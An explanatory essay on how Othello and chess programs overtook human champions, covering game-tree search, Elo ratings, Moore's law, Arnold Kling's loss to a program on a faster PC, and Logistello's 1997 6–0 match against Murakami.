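# How quickly game-playing programs surpassed human champions, and what this implies for AI forecasts

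## Othello, game search, ratings and Moore's law

Computer programs play Othello, chess and several other board games better than any human. Early programs lost to moderately good players, later ones held their own against experts, and eventually the experts stopped winning. How long did that last step take, and why? A forecaster would ask how soon no human will be able to beat a program that plays as well as a strong human today. The economist Arnold Kling, a tournament Othello player, considered this question after he ran a program he used to beat on a faster computer and lost to it. The answer depends on how such programs choose their moves, how players measure strength, and how fast computers improved.

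### The game of Othello

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an 8-by-8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with four discs in the centre. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* require every move to outflank at least one opposing disc. To do this, the player places a disc so that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. All the discs in that line then flip. A player who has no such move misses the turn, and when neither side can move, the side with more discs wins. Each move fills one of the 60 initially empty squares, so a game lasts about 60 moves.

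An Othello player has on average about 10 legal moves to choose from, according to the former world champion Takeshi Murakami (2000, *Othello*). He notes that one move can turn over as many as 18 discs, which makes it very hard for a human to picture the board a few moves later. He gives the case of David Shaman, the 1993 world champion, who thought for several minutes in a 1996 game with five squares left to fill and still missed the only winning move, which any computer would have found instantly.

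### How a program chooses a move

The classic programs for Othello, checkers and chess have two main parts, a search function and an evaluation function, as Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, explains. The search function looks ahead. It tries each legal move, then each reply to that move, then each answer to the reply. Programmers measure this look-ahead in plies, one ply being one move by one player, so a search of depth 8 covers four moves by each side. (The word comes from Arthur Samuel, who wrote an early checkers program; Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, guesses that it is a contraction of "play" or an echo of plywood.)

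Except near the end of a game, the search has to stop before anyone has won. The program then scores each position where the search stopped, using a formula called the evaluation function. It works backwards from these scores, assuming that it will choose the move with the highest score on its own turns and that its opponent will choose the move with the lowest.

Even with a good search, an Othello program plays badly if it evaluates positions by counting discs, although the final count decides the game. In *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program*, Paul Rosenbloom describes a January 1981 game between his program, Iago, and another called The Moor. After 30 moves Iago had 2 discs and The Moor had 32, but The Moor had almost no good moves left, and Iago won 51–13. Because disc counts can mislead in this way, Iago's evaluation function gave weight to the moves open to each side and to discs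 that the opponent could never flip.

The computation needed to look ahead grows exponentially with search depth. If every position has b legal moves, a search to depth d has b^d final positions to score. In Othello, where b is about 10, a six-ply search has about a million.

Alpha-beta search chooses the same move as a search of every line, but it skips lines that cannot change the choice. Suppose a program has two moves available, A and B. It finds that after A, the opponent's best reply leaves a score of 3. The first reply it examines after B leaves a score of 2. The opponent could choose that reply, so B is worth at most 2, and A is better. The program can drop B without examining the other replies.

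The amount of search saved depends on the order in which the program tries moves. In the ideal case, it always tries the best move first. To establish a position's value, it then has to check every move for one side but only one good reply for the other, so the tree of moves branches fully only at every second ply. This halves the exponent, reducing the number of positions examined from about b^d to about b^(d/2). Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved the exact minimum, which Marsland gives as b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1, where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. The table applies both formulas to Othello, with 10 moves a position, and to chess, with 35.

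| Depth in plies | Othello, no pruning | Othello, ideal pruning | Chess, no pruning | Chess, ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 199 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1 million | 1,999 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 100 million | 19,999 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million |

For the same effort, ideal pruning nearly doubles the search depth. Real programs achieve part of that gain. Iago scored about 10,000 final positions for each move, enough for a depth of 4.0 without pruning, and with alpha-beta it averaged 6.3. By the 1990s, programs ordered moves very well. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, tested tournament programs for chess, Othello and checkers on 20 positions each. When a program could cut a search short with several plies still to search, the first move it tried was enough to do so more than nine times in ten. Near the end of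 the search, the Othello program's rate fell to about 75%, so its move ordering could still improve.

### Measuring strength with Elo ratings

The depth of a search is easy to count, but it is not a measure of how well a program plays. For that, chess players use the Elo rating, a number that rises and falls with a player's results. What matters is the difference D between two players' ratings, which predicts the expected score E of the first player:

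E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0, so an expected score of 0.76 could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in 100 games, or fewer wins and some draws. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.50, a 200-point lead gives 0.76 and a 400-point lead gives 0.91. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The international chess federation uses a printed table instead of the formula, and the table in its current regulations, FIDE (2023), gives 0.92 for a 400-point lead. An older handbook text, FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, describes the formula as a close approximation to such tables.

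The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, so it makes no sense to say that a player rated 2400 is twice as good as one rated 1200. Some ratings also use a different scale. In the American Othello ratings that Rosenbloom describes, ten points meant an expected margin of one disc, so a 200-point gap predicted a 42–22 win rather than a score of 0.76.

### Moore's law and what it leaves out

Moore's law is an observation about the number of transistors on a chip. People often quote it as a law about the speed or price of computers, and the difference matters for this question.

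Putting more components on one chip spreads the cost of making it but also raises the share of chips that are defective, so at any time some number of components per chip minimizes the cost per component. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, put that number at 50 in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) and observed that it was doubling roughly every year. At that rate it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

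Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975), he lowered the rate. He split the growth since 1959 into three causes: chips had become about 20 times larger, finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely, and cleverer design had added a further factor of about 100. The gains from design were nearly exhausted because little wasted space remained on the chip. He therefore expected a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade, which is what people now usually mean by Moore's law.

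For a long time, processor speed rose with transistor count, because smaller transistors also switch faster. According to the blog Shape of Code (2026), processor clock rates stopped rising in 2007, while transistors went on shrinking. Chips can also gain speed from design. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, credits specialised circuits as well as higher transistor counts for the gains in AI chips. The industry analyst Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, argues that the cost of a given area of silicon now rises faster than the density of the transistors on it, which would make each transistor more expensive. Computing can still get cheaper when that happens. In a comparison of two Nvidia chips by the research organisation Epoch AI, the recent GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 of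 2016, after inflation, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

Computer speed can fairly be treated as growing roughly in step with the transistor count during the decades when programs caught up with Othello and chess champions. But doubling a program's computing power during play does not double its ability. With ideal pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work by about 3.2 in Othello (the square root of 10) and 5.9 in chess (the square root of 35). Doubling the speed therefore adds about 0.6 of a ply in Othello and 0.4 in chess. Ten years of doubling every two years makes a computer 32 times faster, which adds about three plies in Othello and two in chess.

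Only experiments can show how much those plies improve a program's play, and extra depth doesn't guarantee improvement. Rosenbloom reports that at a tournament at Northwestern University in June 1980, the two worst Othello programs searched 7 to 8 plies ahead, while the better ones managed only 4 or 5. The programs also differed in their evaluation functions, so this shows that a good evaluation function can be worth several plies, not that depth is useless. Rosenbloom himself found that deeper searches improved performance. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) studied chess, Go and three practical fields, including weather prediction. They found that computing power had to grow exponentially for performance to improve in equal steps, which in chess are rating points.

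### What counts as human level

People announce that a program has reached human level on the strength of quite different events, some of which prove much less than others.

A single win over a champion is the weakest sign that a program has surpassed human champions. At the Northwestern tournament, the reigning world champion, Hiroshi Inoue, and the American champion, Jonathan Cerf, each lost to a program. A player rated 200 points below an opponent has an expected score of 0.24 in each game. If there are no draws, that player has about an 81% chance of winning at least one game out of six. We should therefore expect a program to win an isolated game against a champion well before the two are equal.

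Cerf, by then world champion, wrote in 1981 that the top programs were "now equal (if not superior) to the best human players". His opinion is informed evidence, but it is still a judgement, and the tournament he was reviewing had no human entrants.

Victory in a match is better evidence. The Othello program Logistello beat Murakami, then world champion, 6–0 in 1997. If the two had been equal and never drew, Logistello would have won all six games only once in 64 matches, so it is hard to believe they were equal. The size of the gap is much less certain. A lead of 200 rating points would produce a 6–0 score about 19% of the time, and a lead of 400 points about 56% of the time.

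Ratings draw on far more games than any match, but comparing them works only if both are on the same scale. Thompson and colleagues compare the chess program Stockfish, rated 3547 in July 2021, with Magnus Carlsen, whose 2882 in May 2014 was the highest rating any human had reached. Under the Elo formula, a lead of 665 points means an expected score of 0.98 per game. But programs of that strength mostly play one another, and for the years after 2006 Thompson and colleagues had to rely on championships between computers. Stockfish is clearly stronger than Carlsen, but the exact size of its lead over a human opponent is an extrapolation.

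The most useful definition of "human level" is therefore an expected score of about one half against humans of a stated standard. The standard has to be stated because human skill varies so widely that a program can equal a good club player and still be hundreds of rating points below the champion.

The crossing period is the span of years in which the best programs and the best humans each win a substantial share of games. Its length depends on how fast programs gain rating points and on what counts as "substantial". If it means at least 24% of the points in their games for each side, the program has to climb from 200 rating points below the best human to 200 above. If the best human's rating stays constant, that takes eight years at 50 rating points a year and four years at 100. If 9% is enough, the program has to climb 800 rating points, and both times double. A steady climb can still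 look sudden to spectators, because the expected score changes fastest when the players are nearly equal and hardly at all when they are far apart.

Under the Elo formula, a program never becomes literally unbeatable, because any finite rating lead leaves the weaker player some expected score. In practice, results eventually saturate: humans almost never win, and matches no longer measure progress. FIDE's table rounds the expected score to 1.0 for any lead above 735 points, where the formula would still give the weaker player about one point in 70 games. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* gives the example of a grandmaster rated 2650 who gains no rating points from beating a player rated 1900. Calculating a rating from results is also difficult at this extreme. Under FIDE's regulations, the rating difference for a player who wins every game is "necessarily indeterminate" and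 is entered as 800 by convention. Once a program wins every game against humans, it could gain another 500 points without changing its record against them.

Saturation differs from a strength ceiling, which is the limit set by perfect play. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved by computation that Othello is a draw when neither side makes a mistake, so no program can do better than draw against a perfect opponent. The proof required exact results for about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. It came 26 years after Logistello's match, so Othello programs had stopped losing to champions long before anyone could show what perfect play was. Takizawa notes that even superhuman programs had not been perfect.

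Even a program that never loses may not achieve the best possible results against humans. Takizawa's solution is a "weak" one, which means it guarantees at least a draw from the starting position but not that the program will take full advantage of an opponent's mistakes. A "strong" solution would cover every position that can arise, which Takizawa considers out of reach because Othello has some 10^28 positions.

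## One tournament player's loss to the same program on a faster computer

Arnold Kling went from beating an Othello program to losing to it with the purchase of a new computer. The fuller of his two accounts is *Moore's Law, Progress, and Displacement*, an undated essay that introduces a part of his book *Learning Economics*. In it, he calls himself "a reasonably decent player" who came sixth at the 1987 world championship in Milan. The World Othello Federation's *WOC history* confirms that he came sixth, with 7.5 points out of 12, level with the player in fifth. But he misremembers some numbers, recalling more than 30 players from a dozen countries when the official list has 21 from eight.

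At about that time David Parsons wrote one of the better Othello programs for personal computers. Kling ran it on a PC with an Intel 286 processor and beat it easily. A few years later he bought a PC with a 486, loaded Parsons's program from the old disk, and lost every game. On the 286 the program had looked five moves ahead, and on the 486 it looked seven to nine. The old machine would have needed about an hour per move to search that deep, while the new one needed less than a minute.

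Kling told the story again in February 2011 on the economics site Econlib. He stressed that he had used the "exact same disk", but he no longer knew whether the new processor was a 486 or a Pentium. He placed the episode in the late 1980s, which is probably a little early. Intel launched the 486 in 1989 and the Pentium in 1993, and according to the essay, a computer searching nine moves deep beat him in the early 1990s.

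### Does the faster chip explain the extra depth?

By "moves" Kling means plies: in the 2011 account he counts a search from move 25 to move 33 as looking eight moves ahead.

With 10 legal moves in every position and ideal pruning, a five-ply search has to score about 1,100 final positions, a seven-ply search 11,000 and a nine-ply search 110,000. Every two extra plies therefore multiply the work by ten. Kling's times make sense if the hour refers to nine plies, because the 286 would then have needed 36 seconds for five plies, a comfortable pace for a game. If seven plies had taken the hour, five would have taken six minutes, and the program would have spent three hours on its 30 moves.

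To cut an hour to less than a minute, the new computer had to be more than 60 times as fast. A table of Intel processors at Princeton University lists the original 286 at 1 million instructions per second (MIPS) and the original 486 at 20. Low End Mac, a site about older computers, lists a later 66 MHz 486 at 54 MIPS but warns that MIPS ratings predict real performance poorly. The next table starts from one hour for nine plies on the 286 and scales the other times by the MIPS ratings and the amount of computation each depth requires.

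| Search depth | 286 (1 MIPS) | 486 at 25 MHz (20 MIPS) | 486 at 66 MHz (54 MIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 plies | 36 seconds | 2 seconds | under 1 second |
| 7 plies | 6 minutes | 18 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 9 plies | 1 hour | 3 minutes | 67 seconds |

With ideal pruning, either 486 could easily search seven plies in under a minute, but even the faster one would be slightly too slow to search nine. That assumption is generous, because Rosenbloom's program Iago needed about 4.3 times as much work for each extra ply, compared with 3.2 times under ideal pruning. At Iago's rate, two more plies require 19 times as much work, and four require about 350 times as much. Moving to a 486 would take such a program from five plies to seven or slightly more. Kling may have seen the program reach nine in positions with few legal moves. With only five moves to choose from and ideal pruning, a computer 20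 times as fast can search nearly four plies deeper.

So the increase in depth is believable, at least up to seven plies. But it took more hardware progress than Kling suggested in 2011, when he attributed his defeat to "one or two iterations of Moore's Law". His essay gives 110,000 transistors for the 286 and 1,180,000 for the 486, which is 3.4 doublings. Intel gives 134,000 and 1.2 million, or 3.2 doublings, over the seven years between the two launches. Two doublings of speed would have added only about 1.2 plies, even with ideal pruning. Kling's phrase would be accurate if "iterations" meant generations of Intel chips, because only the 386 came between the two. Speed also grew more than the transistor count. The original 486 had nine times as many transistors as the original 286 but ran 20 times as many instructions per second, because its clock was four times as fast and it ran nearly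 five times as many instructions per clock cycle.

Kling's buying pattern made the program's progress look more abrupt than it was. He skipped the 386 and got about seven years of chip development in one purchase. If he had replaced his PC each time speeds doubled, the program would have gained about 0.6 of a ply per upgrade, and he would probably have had some years of mixed results before he stopped winning.

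### How small advantages add up over a game

Small differences in skill can produce lopsided results, which may explain how two to four extra plies turned an easy opponent into an unbeatable one. Kling (1998), in *The Economics of Pop-Tarts*, modeled this effect, although his aim was to explain the success of Microsoft. He guessed that at his peak he found the correct move 65% of the time and that the world champion found it 75% of the time. In the model, each player makes 30 moves, and whoever makes more correct moves wins. Kling concluded that he would be lucky to win 5 games in 100 against the champion.

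The model actually gives him about 16. On average the champion finds 22.5 correct moves and Kling 19.5, a lead of three. Luck makes that lead vary from game to game. If each move is independent of the others, its standard deviation is

√(30 × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.75 × 0.25)) ≈ 3.5

So the typical swing is larger than the lead. Kling comes out ahead in about 16% of games and level in about 8%. He is right that a longer game favours the better player, because the expected lead grows in proportion to the number of moves, while the swing grows only with the square root of that number. But each player would have to make about 100 moves for Kling's share of wins to fall to 5%. With 30 moves each, the champion would have to be right about 82% of the time.

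If a tie counts as half a win, the model's result puts Kling about 240 Elo points below the champion. Winning five games in 100 and tying none would put him about 510 points below.

The model also treats all mistakes as equally serious, but in Othello some lose only a disc or two, while David Shaman's mistake in 1996 was to miss the only winning move. If a player instead loses the first time they make a mistake and their opponent doesn't make one in return, the 65% player beats the 75% player 38% of the time, however long the game lasts. A longer game helps the stronger player only if players can make up for early mistakes with good moves later.

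Kling did not apply this model to his games against the computer, but it implies that a program that won 20% of the points against him would find the correct move about 55% of the time. To win 80%, it would have to find the correct move about 75% of the time, so the faster processor would have had to eliminate nearly half of its mistakes. That is a large improvement to get from searching two plies deeper, though perhaps not from searching four plies deeper.

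Part of the faster computer's advantage may have come late in the game. Once a program can search to the last empty square, it no longer has to estimate anything and plays perfectly. In Computational Complexity's *Othello. Solved* (2023), someone who helped write the 1980s program Excalibur reports that it played perfectly from 14 moves before the end on an original IBM PC. Kling doesn't say in either of his accounts whether Parsons's program searched its endgames this way. If it did, a faster chip would have let it start playing perfectly a few moves sooner.

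A chess experiment that ran the same program on slower and faster computers makes Kling's story easier to believe. In *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, Carlini (2026) tested an unchanged 1996 program, Crafty, on a 1996 PC and on a modern one. At one second a move, its rating rose from 1999 to 2614. Kling's upgrade was much smaller, so a closer comparison is Carlini's test of Crafty on the old PC with ten seconds a move instead of one. The extra time raised its rating by 384 points, with a margin of error of 80 or 90 points on each rating. A gain of that size would cut an opponent's score against the program from 75% to 25%. Such an opponent would lose five games in a row about a quarter of the time, and Kling does not say how many games he played.

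### What the case is evidence for

Most comparisons of old and new programs mix better hardware with better software, but Kling ran the program from the same disk and was its opponent on both computers. His comparison is therefore good evidence that a faster processor alone can make a fixed program much stronger. The main doubt is whether Kling played as well in the later games. His tournament career began in 1981 and lasted about ten years, so he may have been past his best when he bought the new PC. He also published no scores of these games.

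The case is weak evidence of when programs passed the world champions. Kling was well below champion level by his own estimate, so programs may have passed the champions later than his loss. But Parsons's program ran on a home PC and was not necessarily the strongest Othello program of its time, so a stronger one may have passed them earlier. Jonathan Cerf had judged the top programs at least equal to the best humans as early as 1981. According to the Othello page at djm.cc, the program BILL 3.0 searched an average of eight plies deep in the middle game in 1990 and beat Brian Rose, then the highest-rated American, by 56–8. Rose had finished just ahead of Kling in the main stage at Milan. That is a single game, and two programs that search equally deep are not necessarily equally strong, but the result suggests that Kling was not the only leading American player struggling against programs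 by then.

Parsons's program could still lose on a 486, even though the faster computer let it search deeper. A reader who replied to the 2011 post under the name Cryptomys remembered winning a tournament game against it by running it out of time, probably on a 486 at about 40 MHz.

When the program became better than Kling also depends on how much time it had per move. Parsons crushed Kling at the 1988 US championship, before Intel had launched the 486, though Kling did not think Parsons was the better player overall. According to the Econlib post, Parsons had run Kling's usual openings through the program beforehand and found lines that refuted them. An hour per move is too slow for a tournament game but acceptable for preparation at home. The program was therefore already finding moves that beat Kling while he could still defeat it at normal speed.

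A single jump in speed also cannot establish a general rule, because it does not show how much the next tenfold increase would have added, or whether a program with a poor evaluation function would have gained as much.

### Kling's lesson about displacement

Kling writes that economists are used to slow compound growth, such as labour productivity rising by one or two per cent a year. At two per cent, productivity takes about 35 years to double. The computing power that a given sum buys doubles roughly every two years, and Kling argues that any economic process growing that fast is disruptive. He gave up tournament Othello, discouraged that computers had become so much better than he was, and wrote, "I have been displaced in Othello." He considered such displacement one of the mixed blessings of technology, and used his own case to introduce predictions about which parts of the economy would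 see it next.

In 2011 he described the experience as facing a rival "whose ability is doubling every 18 months or so". This overstates the program's improvement, because computing power doubled while its search depth rose only from five plies to somewhere between seven and nine. But a program's ability doesn't have to double for it to displace a person. A program that improves steadily will overtake a person whose skill stays the same, provided it can keep improving past that person's level.

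Hardware also explains less of what happened afterwards than Kling implies. He notes that a computer beat him in the early 1990s by looking nine moves ahead and that his current laptop could look ahead twenty. Searching those 11 extra moves would take about 300,000 times as much computation, even with ideal pruning. That is 18 doublings in speed, or 36 years at one doubling every two years. The most recent chip in the Princeton table, a Pentium 4 from 2004, is rated at 350 times the speed of the original 486, enough for about five extra moves. Better software probably supplied much of the rest, for example by searching unpromising lines less deeply. The Econlib account does mention that the generation of programs after Parsons's scored positions using a database of past games.

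Displacement in a game also differs from displacement at work, where an employer can give a person's job to a machine. No computer took Kling's place in tournaments. His opponents there were still mostly human, and he left because he was discouraged. He still expected Othello between humans to remain interesting, because he thought good play branches into too many lines for anyone to memorize. He reached this conclusion after having Zebra, one of the later programs, play both sides of an opening partly named after him. The result was something like 33–31, and several other openings came out just as close.

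## What matches between Othello champions and programs show

Kling was not a champion, so his loss doesn't show when programs passed the best humans. Games between programs and champions can show this, but there are surprisingly few of them. In 1980 the world champion won most of his games against programs, and in 1997 another world champion lost all six of his. The evidence for the years between is mostly single games, one online tournament and people's opinions.

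### Programs against champions in 1980 and 1981

In 1980 the program The Moor won one game of a six-game match against Hiroshi Inoue, then world champion. If that share of wins reflected its true strength, The Moor was about 280 Elo points weaker than Inoue. But six games give only a rough estimate. A program exactly as strong as Inoue would win at most one game in about 11% of such matches, and a program 800 points weaker would still win at least one in about 6% of them.

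The Northwestern tournament in June of that year supports the same conclusion. Inoue and the American champion, Jonathan Cerf, each lost to a program there, though Inoue's loss may be the same game that The Moor won. Rosenbloom's Iago, one of the six programs in the field, lost to both men. *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* reports that Iago came fifth, with three wins, a draw and a loss against the other programs. Inoue beat it 43–21, and at one stage he made six moves in a row because Iago had no legal reply.

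Rosenbloom then rewrote the way Iago evaluated positions. In January 1981, Iago won all eight of its games at the Santa Cruz Open, against a field of twenty programs that included Northwestern's best. In his review of the tournament, Cerf, by then world champion, called the top programs at least equal to the best humans.

Cerf knew from experience how such programs played, because he had beaten Iago and lost to another program only seven months earlier. But he was judging the new programs from games they had played against each other. Those games were very uneven, with an average winning margin of 27.9 discs, so Iago's perfect score shows that it was the best program in the field but is little evidence of how it would have done against Cerf. Rosenbloom reports no new games between Iago and a champion, only that it routinely beat everyone in his computer science department, including him.

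Rosenbloom did have some indirect evidence. Cerf had won the second game of the 1980 world championship match against Takuya Mimura by 43–21. When Rosenbloom had Iago finish the game from the position after 38 moves, Mimura's side won 34–30. If Iago's moves were better than the finalists', Mimura lost a winning position in the last third of the game. This is only suggestive, because Iago could not calculate the correct result with 22 squares left to fill either. Still, it fits later champions' reports that humans lose most of their ground to programs late in the game.

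Cerf's comparison also calls for caution because the best human players of 1981 were probably weaker than those of the 1990s. Othello went on sale in Japan in 1973 and had its first world championship in 1977. Rosenbloom knew of only one book about it in English, and he thought its advice did more harm than good. A program could have matched the 1981 champion and then fallen behind as human players learned more about the game.

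### Scattered evidence from 1982 to 1996

Rosenbloom notes that programs did not take part in human Othello tournaments at the time. This largely explains why there is so little evidence from the next sixteen years. Two strong humans could meet without special arrangements, but a game between a champion and a program needed an organiser and usually a sponsor.

In December 1986, a contributor to the online discussion *Othello Game in C with Lookahead* wrote that he knew many extremely good players and was sure they could beat all but the best three or four programs in the world. He was, by his own account, well below the average tournament player, yet he had also beaten several programs that played with decent strategy. This is hearsay, but it suggests that ordinary good programs were still beatable in 1986, while a few exceptional ones may already have been level with very good humans or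 ahead of them.

BILL, which Kai-Fu Lee and Sanjoy Mahajan wrote at the end of the 1980s, was one of the exceptional ones. Its 56–8 win over Brian Rose is the best-known result of the period. Rose was a serious opponent. In Econlib's *my othello care* (2011), Kling names him as one of two rivals who were better than Kling himself, and Othello Club's *World Othello Championship History* lists him as third in the world as late as 2004. The 48-disc margin is also far larger than a lucky win would usually produce. But it was only one game, and Rose had not yet won a world championship when he played BILL. The FAQ at djm.cc that records the result cautiously concluded from it in 1992 that the best programs "may have reached or surpassed" the best humans.

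By then, some people believed that human players were avoiding matches against programs. In a May 1993 article in the computer magazine *Byte*, "Losing the Human Edge", Hans Berliner, an artificial intelligence researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said that human Othello players, "sensing the potential for defeat, are refusing all computer challenges". A French player sent the article to Takeshi Murakami in Japan, who writes that he felt "pure anger". Japan had won most of the world titles, but as far as he knew, nobody had invited any of the top Japanese players. He wrote to Berliner that he would accept a challenge from any player, "living or otherwise". Berliner tried to set up a match, but his wife fell ill, he could not find sponsors, and it never took place.

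So fear of losing does not explain why there was no match in 1993. But Berliner was partly right about the mood among players. When Murakami later agreed to play a different program, some Japanese players tried to talk him out of it. They worried that if he lost, people would conclude that Othello was as simple as it looks.

A 1994 result suggests that a human could still keep up with the best programs, at least in a short event. The computer scientist Michael Buro entered his program Logistello in almost every international tournament open to programs from October 1993 onwards. His *Tournament Results* includes one played on the Internet Othello Server in 1994, which a program called REV won with 4.5 points out of 5. Logistello and a human, Colin Springer, tied for second with 4 points each. If the entry "0-1-0" after Springer's name follows the order used elsewhere in the list (wins, draws,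 losses), he and Logistello drew a game.

If programs had been far out of reach by 1994, Springer would have been very unlikely to tie with Logistello over five rounds. But he may have met some of the weaker programs on the way. The list covers twelve later open tournaments of this kind, up to 1997, and no unaided human finished in the top three of any of them. (A human working with the program Kitty did so four times but never came first.) The list doesn't give the number of humans who entered, so strong players may have kept trying and failing, or they may have stopped entering.

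Matthew Ginsberg, who organised an event for game-playing programs in 1997, thought programs had approached championship level much later than Cerf did. *Silicon Champions of the Game* (Peterson, 1997) quotes him as saying that ten years earlier no computer had been close to that level in any of the seven games at his event, including Othello. Ginsberg was generalising about a whole field, and his claim looks wrong for at least one of the other games, because Berliner's backgammon program had beaten the world champion in a match before Rosenbloom wrote his report on Iago. For Othello, I would trust Cerf's opinion more, since he had played the programs himself.

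### Logistello's matches in 1997

Logistello played two strong Japanese players within eight days in the summer of 1997. On 31 July it played Tetsuya Nakajima, who had just won the Meijin, one of Japan's most prestigious titles. They played two games over the internet as part of Ginsberg's event, with 30 minutes per player per game. *Tetsuya Nakajima vs. Logistello* (1997) records that Logistello won 39–25 and 35–29. In the second game, Logistello was still playing moves from its stored openings at move 29, and the predicted result of its endgame search then changed several times before settling on a narrow win.

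The match against Murakami began in Princeton on 4 August. Buro had written to him in 1995 to ask whether he was still interested in playing a program. The match became a much bigger event when Murakami won the world championship in 1996, and bigger still when Kasparov lost to the chess computer Deep Blue in May 1997. Six Japanese television stations sent crews.

The conditions were about as fair to the human as one could ask. The *Match Rules* gave each side two hours per game, had the players alternate colours, and gave Murakami five extra minutes if Logistello's operator made a mistake on the board and didn't correct it before pressing the clock. The tournament director was David Parsons, whose own program had beaten Kling. Logistello ran on an ordinary PC with a 233 MHz Pentium Pro. According to the organisers' *Frequently asked questions about the match*, Murakami could prepare with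 hundreds of the program's earlier games, and Buro had published all of its methods. The prize was $4,000. The organisers also decided to play all six games even if one side won the first four, because 4–2 and 6–0 would mean very different things.

It ended 6–0. Althoefer (1997), in *Othello man machine match*, posted the scores to an online newsgroup:

| Game | Black | Logistello's discs | Murakami's discs |
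|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Murakami | 48 | 16 |
| 2 | Logistello | 48 | 16 |
| 3 | Murakami | 38 | 26 |
| 4 | Logistello | 55 | 9 |
| 5 | Murakami | 38 | 26 |
| 6 | Logistello | 37 | 27 |

Murakami had studied transcripts of Logistello's games and thought his chances of winning the match were very slim, but he hoped to take at least one of the six games. If he considered that an even bet, he was giving himself about an 11% chance in each game, which corresponds to being rated about 365 Elo points below Logistello. According to Althoefer, several other strong players were more optimistic and maintained until the day before the match that humans were still better than programs when the conditions were fair and money was at stake.

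By Murakami's description, he and Logistello looked ahead to fairly similar depths in the middle of the game. He followed several lines for 10 to 15 plies, which he considers about the limit for a human. Logistello searched every line to 14 plies and promising ones to 22. But Murakami could check only a few lines and could easily lose track of which discs had flipped.

Once about 24 empty squares remained, the contest became hopeless for Murakami, because Logistello could work out the result under perfect play within six minutes. If it was ahead, it would make no more mistakes, whereas Murakami would still have to find about twelve correct moves to keep a lead. He writes that he had rarely seen a game in which both human players got their last twelve moves right. In the fifth game, he made the 35th move knowing only that he seemed to be slightly behind. Logistello then searched for about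 three minutes and calculated that it would win by at least 34–30.

He finished the fourth game with nine discs and felt that he had never lost that way to a human. He told a reporter, "I was like Carl Lewis competing with a motorcycle." The newspaper printed "like a car", which he blames on his pronunciation. He felt no frustration afterwards, because he had played his best and believed he would have lost "even if I had been 10 times stronger".

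It seems unlikely that Murakami was past his best or a weak champion. He had won 15 of his 18 games at the 1996 world championship, counting the semi-final and final, and he won the title again in 1998. According to *About the players*, he had also come second in the all-Japan championship ten years before the match and won it in 1996. But he was not clearly the best player in the world. A world championship lasts only a few days, and Murakami had reached the final by winning the deciding game of his semi-final 35–29, after a position in which he had only one winning move.

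Logistello retired from tournaments in January 1998. It played one more match in 2002, against Kenta Tominaga, who won the world championship five years later. The web page *Logistello* (2013) mentions this match without giving a score, and *Michael Buro's Publication List* includes a two-page report on it in a computer games journal. The match matters little for dating when programs surpassed human champions, because Logistello was already well ahead of a world champion in 1997.

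### How large a lead a 6–0 score proves

Logistello was almost certainly stronger than Murakami, but it is harder to say by how much. One way to set a lower limit is to ask how small the program's advantage could have been if the result was not to be a fluke, where a fluke means something with less than a 5% chance. If Logistello wins each game with probability p, independently of the others, it wins all six with probability p^6. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

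p = 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.607

Under the Elo formula, a player who wins 61% of games is about 75 points stronger than the opponent. Winning every game of the match is therefore compatible with an advantage this modest. Adding the two games against Nakajima makes eight wins out of eight and raises the limit to p ≈ 0.688, or about 137 points. This treats Nakajima and Murakami as equally strong and ignores the difference between 30 minutes and two hours of thinking time.

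The results set no upper limit on the programs' lead. When a reader of the newsgroup asked whether the 6–0 score was totally unexpected, Jay Scott, who ran a website about machine learning in games, answered that the top programs were about as far ahead of the best humans as Kasparov was ahead of a chess player rated 2000. A lead that large, roughly 800 points, would make a 6–0 score about 94% likely. The match is consistent with his estimate, but also with a lead half that size.

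The final disc counts give some information that the win count doesn't. Logistello beat Murakami by an average of 24 discs. The margins had a standard deviation of about 15 discs, so the standard error of the average is about 6. By the usual statistical test, if Logistello's true average lead were less than about 12 discs, an average margin this large would occur less than 5% of the time. The old American ratings counted ten points per disc, so a lead of 12 to 24 discs corresponds to 120 to 240 points.

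We can convert these margins into Elo points by estimating how often a player with a given average lead would win. If margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 discs, a player with an average lead of 24 discs wins about 95% of games, which corresponds to roughly 500 Elo points. A player with an average lead of 12 discs wins about 79%, or 230 points. I would not rely heavily on either figure, because the standard deviation comes from just six games, and margins are a slightly odd measure when a program may look first for any winning move and only then for the one that wins by most. Still, the margins make a lead as small as 75 Elo points look unlikely.

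All of these calculations concern Murakami, but people usually want to make a claim about the best human player. If another player was 75 points stronger than Murakami, the smallest lead that the wins alone support would disappear, but the larger leads that the margins suggest would not.

### When programs passed the champions

Programs had clearly overtaken the world champion by August 1997. It is unclear how long before that the two were evenly matched, and the evidence fits two quite different histories.

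On one account, Cerf was right. The best programs matched the champions in about 1981, surpassed them during the 1980s, and had been ahead for years before anyone organised a proper match. BILL's crushing win over Rose fits this account, as does the 1986 remark about the best three or four programs. On the other account, the programs of 1981 were good but overrated, or human play improved enough to stay ahead of them for a while. The programs then caught up around 1990, and Springer's 1994 result came near the end of the period when a human could still compete. The whole change would then have taken only a few years, which is closer to how Kling remembers it.

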